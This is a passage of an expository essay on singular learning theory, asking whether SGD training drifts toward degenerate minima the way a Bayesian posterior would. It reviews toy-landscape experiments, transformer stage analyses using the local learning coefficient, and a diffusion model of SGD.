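Most large models train with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size. That could undo the trapping, because a parameter with tiny gradients still takes sizable steps. Adam would probably keep the runs in the fourth landscape moving along the line, though Corlouer and Macé didn't test this. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, extend the theory of collapse to Adam and its variant AdamW, but only when the inward pull outweighs the outward push of the noise. They checked this on pairs of neurons in a small Transformer learning modular arithmetic with AdamW. The condition held at 50 to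 62% of checkpoints, and the average movement was inward at 63 to 74%. Periodic instabilities interrupted the collapse and restarted it. Trapping therefore seems to occur intermittently under Adam, though the evidence comes from one small model.

Ramachandran and Sra also find that the collapse happens in discrete steps, as groups of neurons merge. In the same Transformer, three bursts of merging came just before the network went from memorizing its training examples to solving new ones. They don't claim that the mergers were the only cause of this change.

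Corlouer and Macé acknowledge that their toy models are far from such networks. The models have one or two parameters, their outputs are linear in the input, and the data are independent Gaussian draws. Activation functions such as ReLU break the linearity, and Corlouer and Macé write that the conditions under which noise and curvature remain proportional are then not precisely known. They consider it plausible that their observations generalize, citing work that relies partly on numerical evidence. They add that developers don't usually train large language models to convergence, and that the critical points of large networks tend to be saddle points. At a saddle the loss curves downward in some direction, so SGD can often leave by ordinary descent. For future work they suggest studying more realistic landscapes and using stochastic differential equations, but they warn that a continuous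 approximation might miss important properties of SGD. Their first landscape supports this warning, because no continuous path crosses its barrier.

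## Murfet, Hoogland and Timaeus, the readers, and later research

Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, helped build a research program on Watanabe's theory, and it is to this program that the question of whether SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner matters most. In January 2023 Hoogland published an introduction on the forum LessWrong, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, arguing that the most degenerate points of minimum loss have an outsized effect on learning. These points lower the effective number of parameters, which would explain why large networks do well on data they weren't trained on.

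Later that month Hoogland informally described how SGD might find such points. A random walker moves on two closed loops that cross at one point. The crossing has four neighboring points instead of two, so in the long run the walker visits it twice as often as any other point. Similarly, SGD noise late in training would move a network at random among equally good parameters, and the most degenerate points would trap it. Hoogland called this hand-waving and told readers not to take it too seriously as a model of SGD. This account depends on noise that acts along the minima, and Corlouer and Macé's models have no such noise.

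Murfet's case for the theory doesn't depend on that picture. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, he starts from the classical theorems of Bayesian statistics, which say that the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the most likely parameter as data accumulate. Those theorems assume that different parameters give different models, which isn't true of neural networks. A rigorous Bayesian theory of neural networks therefore requires proving theorems as general as Watanabe's. This is a good argument about which Bayesian theory to use, but it doesn't show whether a network trained by SGD learns like a Bayesian.

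Hoogland's research organization, Timaeus, was announced in October 2023. Much of its work is in developmental interpretability, the study of how structures form inside a network during training, and its main tool is the LLC. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Filan (2024) interviewed Hoogland about a refined LLC that can measure a single component of a network, and about its use in finding a new circuit in language models. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compared the field to early steam engineering, which needed a science of engines to prevent disasters. The hope is that a theory relating training data to internal structure will help with interpretability and alignment.

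### Phase transitions in a toy model

Researchers speak of dynamical phase transitions as well as Bayesian ones. Dynamical transitions happen during training, typically when the loss drops suddenly after a plateau. *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations* (2023) quotes Murfet explaining the difference and doubting that dynamical transitions have an agreed formal definition.

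Chen, Lau, Murfet and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, looked for both kinds of phase transition in one small network. The network compresses six inputs, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two hidden numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. Its weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, one per input. Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons of arrows are critical points of the loss. In a 5-gon the network represents five inputs and drops the sixth, while in a 6-gon it represents all six.

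| Arrangement | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5-gon, positive bias on the dropped input | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Moving from the 5-gon to the 6-gon fixes three parameters that were free: the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias. Fixing each one adds 1/2 to λ.

The free energy formula then predicts a switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon as data accumulate. Its first two terms alone put the switch at about 1,000 data points, with the loss halved because the model's log-likelihood uses half the squared error. The omitted constants could change this estimate considerably. The middle arrangement should never dominate, since it has the same λ as the 6-gon and a higher loss. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at different data sizes and found that the main predicted transition occurs.

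They then trained the network with SGD. The loss fell in steps, and the estimated λ jumped at each drop. They propose that a Bayesian phase transition underlies each dynamical transition, and call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

The SGD evidence here is weaker than the Bayesian evidence. Any method that reduces the loss will tend to move from high-loss critical points to low-loss ones, and here the low-loss ones have higher λ, so the rise in λ could be a by-product of ordinary descent. Chen and colleagues themselves cite earlier work on deep linear networks that describes gradient descent moving through saddle points of decreasing loss, without using a posterior.

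In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer and Macé gave all their minima the same loss, so descent can't favor one over another and any preference must come from degeneracy, noise or the starting point. SGD followed the posterior on only some of the landscapes. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis therefore can't rest on a general tendency of SGD to move toward low λ. The result doesn't refute the hypothesis, which concerns transitions where the loss falls.

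### Stages in transformer training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, again including Murfet, applied the LLC to two transformers, the type of network behind large language models. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The other, with about 50,000 parameters, was trained to predict the next output in a series of inputs and noisy outputs from a random linear function.

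Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ at checkpoints throughout training. The estimator, from Lau and colleagues, samples parameters near the checkpoint w*, with a penalty for straying too far, and compares losses:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled parameters − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of data points and β sets how strongly sampling is weighted toward low loss. In a more degenerate region, more of the nearby parameters have low loss, so the estimate is smaller.

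They plotted the estimate against the logarithm of training time and treated its plateaus as boundaries between stages. Then they checked separately what each network had learned. The language model went through five stages:

- In the first it learned to predict a token from the one before it.
- In the second it learned common longer sequences.
- During the third and fourth it built an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it then.

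The fifth had no such clear counterpart. The regression transformer first learned the best answer that ignores the examples, then learned to use them, and then specialized to the kind of functions it had seen in training. Other random seeds gave similar stages. In the regression model, Hessian-based statistics didn't show clear boundaries between stages, which supports using λ rather than curvature.

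The link to Bayesian learning is looser. Hoogland and colleagues call it an analogy that informed their method, and say the general connection remains to be understood. In some of the stages they found, the LLC falls, which doesn't fit the simple version of the analogy. In a Bayesian phase transition, the posterior normally moves to a region with a lower loss and a higher λ. If the new region had a lower λ and no higher loss, the leading terms would make its free energy lower at every sample size, so on those terms the posterior would favor it from the start. Hoogland and colleagues note that lower-order terms may play a role. SGD might also arrive late simply because it takes many steps to get there.

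Corlouer and Macé's toy experiments cast doubt on the explanation for the stages, but not on the measurements. If SGD can stall where the posterior would move on, explaining the order and timing of the stages requires a theory of SGD as well as a theory of free energy. The measurements are unaffected because the estimator samples the landscape around whatever point SGD has reached, whether or not a Bayesian learner would have gone there. A more pressing worry about the measurements is that the LLC is defined at a local minimum, while a network in mid-training usually isn't at one. Hoogland and colleagues apply the estimator anyway and get stable values when the penalty for moving away from the network's current point is strong enough.

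### Ties to the program, and readers

Corlouer knew people in this program, but the January 2025 CV shows no work for Timaeus. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* thanks Edmund Lau for feedback and suggestions on the experiments. Lau was a lead author of both the toy-model paper and the paper that introduced the LLC. It also thanks Zach Furman, another author of the LLC paper, for comments, along with Adam Shai and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. PIBBSS supported the work, and Rory Greig funded part of it in the last quarter of 2023.

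In a May 2025 copy of LessWrong's *Singular Learning Theory* topic page, the post had one comment and 56 points, which ranked it 22nd of the page's 45 posts. The comment reads "Possibly related" and usefully gives the title of *Stochastic Collapse*, the 2023 paper on trapping in real networks, which the post doesn't cite.

### The objection that nothing draws SGD to singular points

A year before the post, LessWrong users had argued over the same gap. In June 2023 Ege Erdil published *My impression of singular learning theory*, a simplified account in which a network's parameters take finitely many values. Erdil assumed that SGD ends up at each parameter setting with probability proportional to exp(−βL), where L is the loss and β depends on the learning rate. SGD would then favor functions that many settings implement, which Erdil argued tend to be simple.

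One commenter objected that this idea goes back to the 1990s and needs no algebraic geometry. Singular learning theory adds to it a preference for the points where several valleys of low loss meet. The commenter could see why SGD would be drawn to broad valleys, but saw no mechanism that would draw it to those points.

Erdil answered that the exponential formula already accounts for the geometry. Another commenter gave the example of the model w₁w₂x, whose minima form a cross, and said the theory predicts that gradient descent is more likely to end up at the origin. Neither commenter gave a mechanism, and both assumed that SGD has reached the distribution exp(−βL), which is the point in dispute.

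The theory also gives less reason to expect the origin than the replies suggest, because only the multiplicity favors it. Erdil counted the parameter settings that implement the zero function and wrongly concluded that, in the limit, nearly all of them lie in a small disk around the origin. If products w₁w₂ smaller than δ count as zero, the disk has an area of order δ, while the four arms outside it have a larger total area, of order δ log(1/δ).

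SGD, however, can be drawn to the origin in this example, and the reason takes two lines. Every batch moves the parameters by −g(w₂, w₁), where g is the learning rate times the batch average of the input multiplied by the prediction error. After the step,

w₁² − w₂² becomes (1 − g²)(w₁² − w₂²)

If the targets are noisy, as in Corlouer and Macé's experiments, g² averages η²/B on the cross. The difference w₁² − w₂² then keeps shrinking, and the origin is the only point on the cross where it is zero. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 20, the difference halves about every 139,000 steps. But the commenter's loss has no target noise, so SGD stops wherever it first lands on the cross.

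So the objector was right to ask for a mechanism. The mechanism here depends on noisy targets and does not involve counting parameters.

Commenters in the thread also offered some evidence against the exponential formula. Erdil conceded that a rigorous derivation is difficult because the size of SGD noise may vary across the landscape, but he expected the variation to be negligible. Someone then pointed to a paper suggesting that it isn't. A later commenter worked out the learning rate at which SGD would amount to a Bayesian update on all the data, and arrived at essentially the formula of Mandt and colleagues. For a network with a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens in batches of a million, the formula gives a rate of about 100,000, whereas engineers use rates well below 1. The commenter called this a "pretty bad prediction" and concluded that the picture leaves out something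 important.

By 2026 Furman was describing the effect of degeneracy on SGD much as Corlouer and Macé had. A network's parameters determine a function, and the function determines the loss. If moving in some direction doesn't change the function, the gradient in that direction is zero by the chain rule, which makes it hard for SGD to leave a degenerate region. Furman distinguishes this from the Bayesian effect, which comes from degenerate solutions taking up more of the parameter space, and holds that both effects favor more degenerate solutions.

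The toy landscapes show that the two can also differ. Trapping favors degenerate points over sharp ones, but it doesn't rank degenerate points as λ does, because SGD stays at the first one it reaches.

### SGD as slow diffusion

Corlouer and Macé suggested using stochastic differential equations in future work. These lead to a Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability distribution drifts and spreads over time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker used a version of this equation in *Almost Bayesian*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The paper cites *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* but not Corlouer and Macé's post.

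They start from the observation that late in training, a network's weights move away from their earlier position more slowly than a random walk would. A random walker's typical distance from its start grows as the square root of time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker compare SGD to a particle spreading through a porous material, where dead ends and narrow channels slow it down. λ describes how much low-loss space a region contains. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how quickly SGD explores that space. Near a critical point the distance R should then grow as

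R(t) ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ))

They argue that d_s can't exceed λ, because SGD can't visit more low-loss space than exists. The exponent is therefore at most 1/2, the value for a random walk. In their account, large volumes of low loss trap SGD and slow its spread. With d_s fixed, a lower λ would raise the exponent, so d_s has to fall as well for the exponent to match this account.

To find where SGD settles, they replace the noise with a single diffusion coefficient, D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s), where ξ is the length scale over which they average the landscape. Within a region where D is roughly constant, the steady distribution is proportional to exp(−L/D), if a steady state exists. The posterior after m data points is proportional to the prior times exp(−mL). Raising the SGD distribution to the power mD, which statisticians call tempering, and multiplying by the prior therefore gives the posterior.

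Their first tests concerned movement. They trained many small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and followed three small language models and three image classifiers. The predicted power law fitted very well, with exponents of 0.32 to 0.49 for the language models and below 0.005 for the classifiers. But we learn little about λ from this, because they fitted the exponent first and then multiplied it by 2λ to get d_s. Checking that d_s is below λ is therefore the same as checking that the exponent is below 1/2, whatever the value of λ. A better sign is that average λ was strongly correlated with total distance moved across the MNIST networks, at least for large batches and low learning rates.

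The second test is directly relevant to Corlouer and Macé's question. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical networks to separate two interleaved crescents of points, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share of the SGD runs with its share of an approximate posterior. Before tempering, one cluster had a larger share of the SGD runs than of the posterior, but after tempering the shares almost matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (zero would be a perfect match).

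The number makes the match look more impressive than it is, because they tuned ξ on the same runs, checking which values brought the predicted SGD distribution close to the observed one. The choice of ξ also matters a great deal. Because the exponent 2 − 2λ/d_s is never positive, a lower λ means faster diffusion when ξ is above 1 and slower diffusion when ξ is below 1, as it was at the fitted value of 0.5. A test with ξ fixed in advance, or carried over from another dataset, would be much more convincing.

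The model also drops the feature that matters most in the toy landscapes, which is that noise vanishes in degenerate directions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker first assume, as Corlouer and Macé do, that the noise is proportional to the Hessian, so it does vanish in those directions. They then prove that for small learning rates or large batches the noise matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, meaning equal noise in all directions. The proof works because the whole matrix shrinks to zero, and any such matrix is close to a multiple of the identity. It doesn't show that the differences between directions become small relative to the noise itself.

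This difference determines what happens on the line in the fourth landscape. Equal noise in all directions, however weak, would make runs wander along the line, and they could eventually settle into a steady distribution. The actual noise is zero on the line, so runs stop there.
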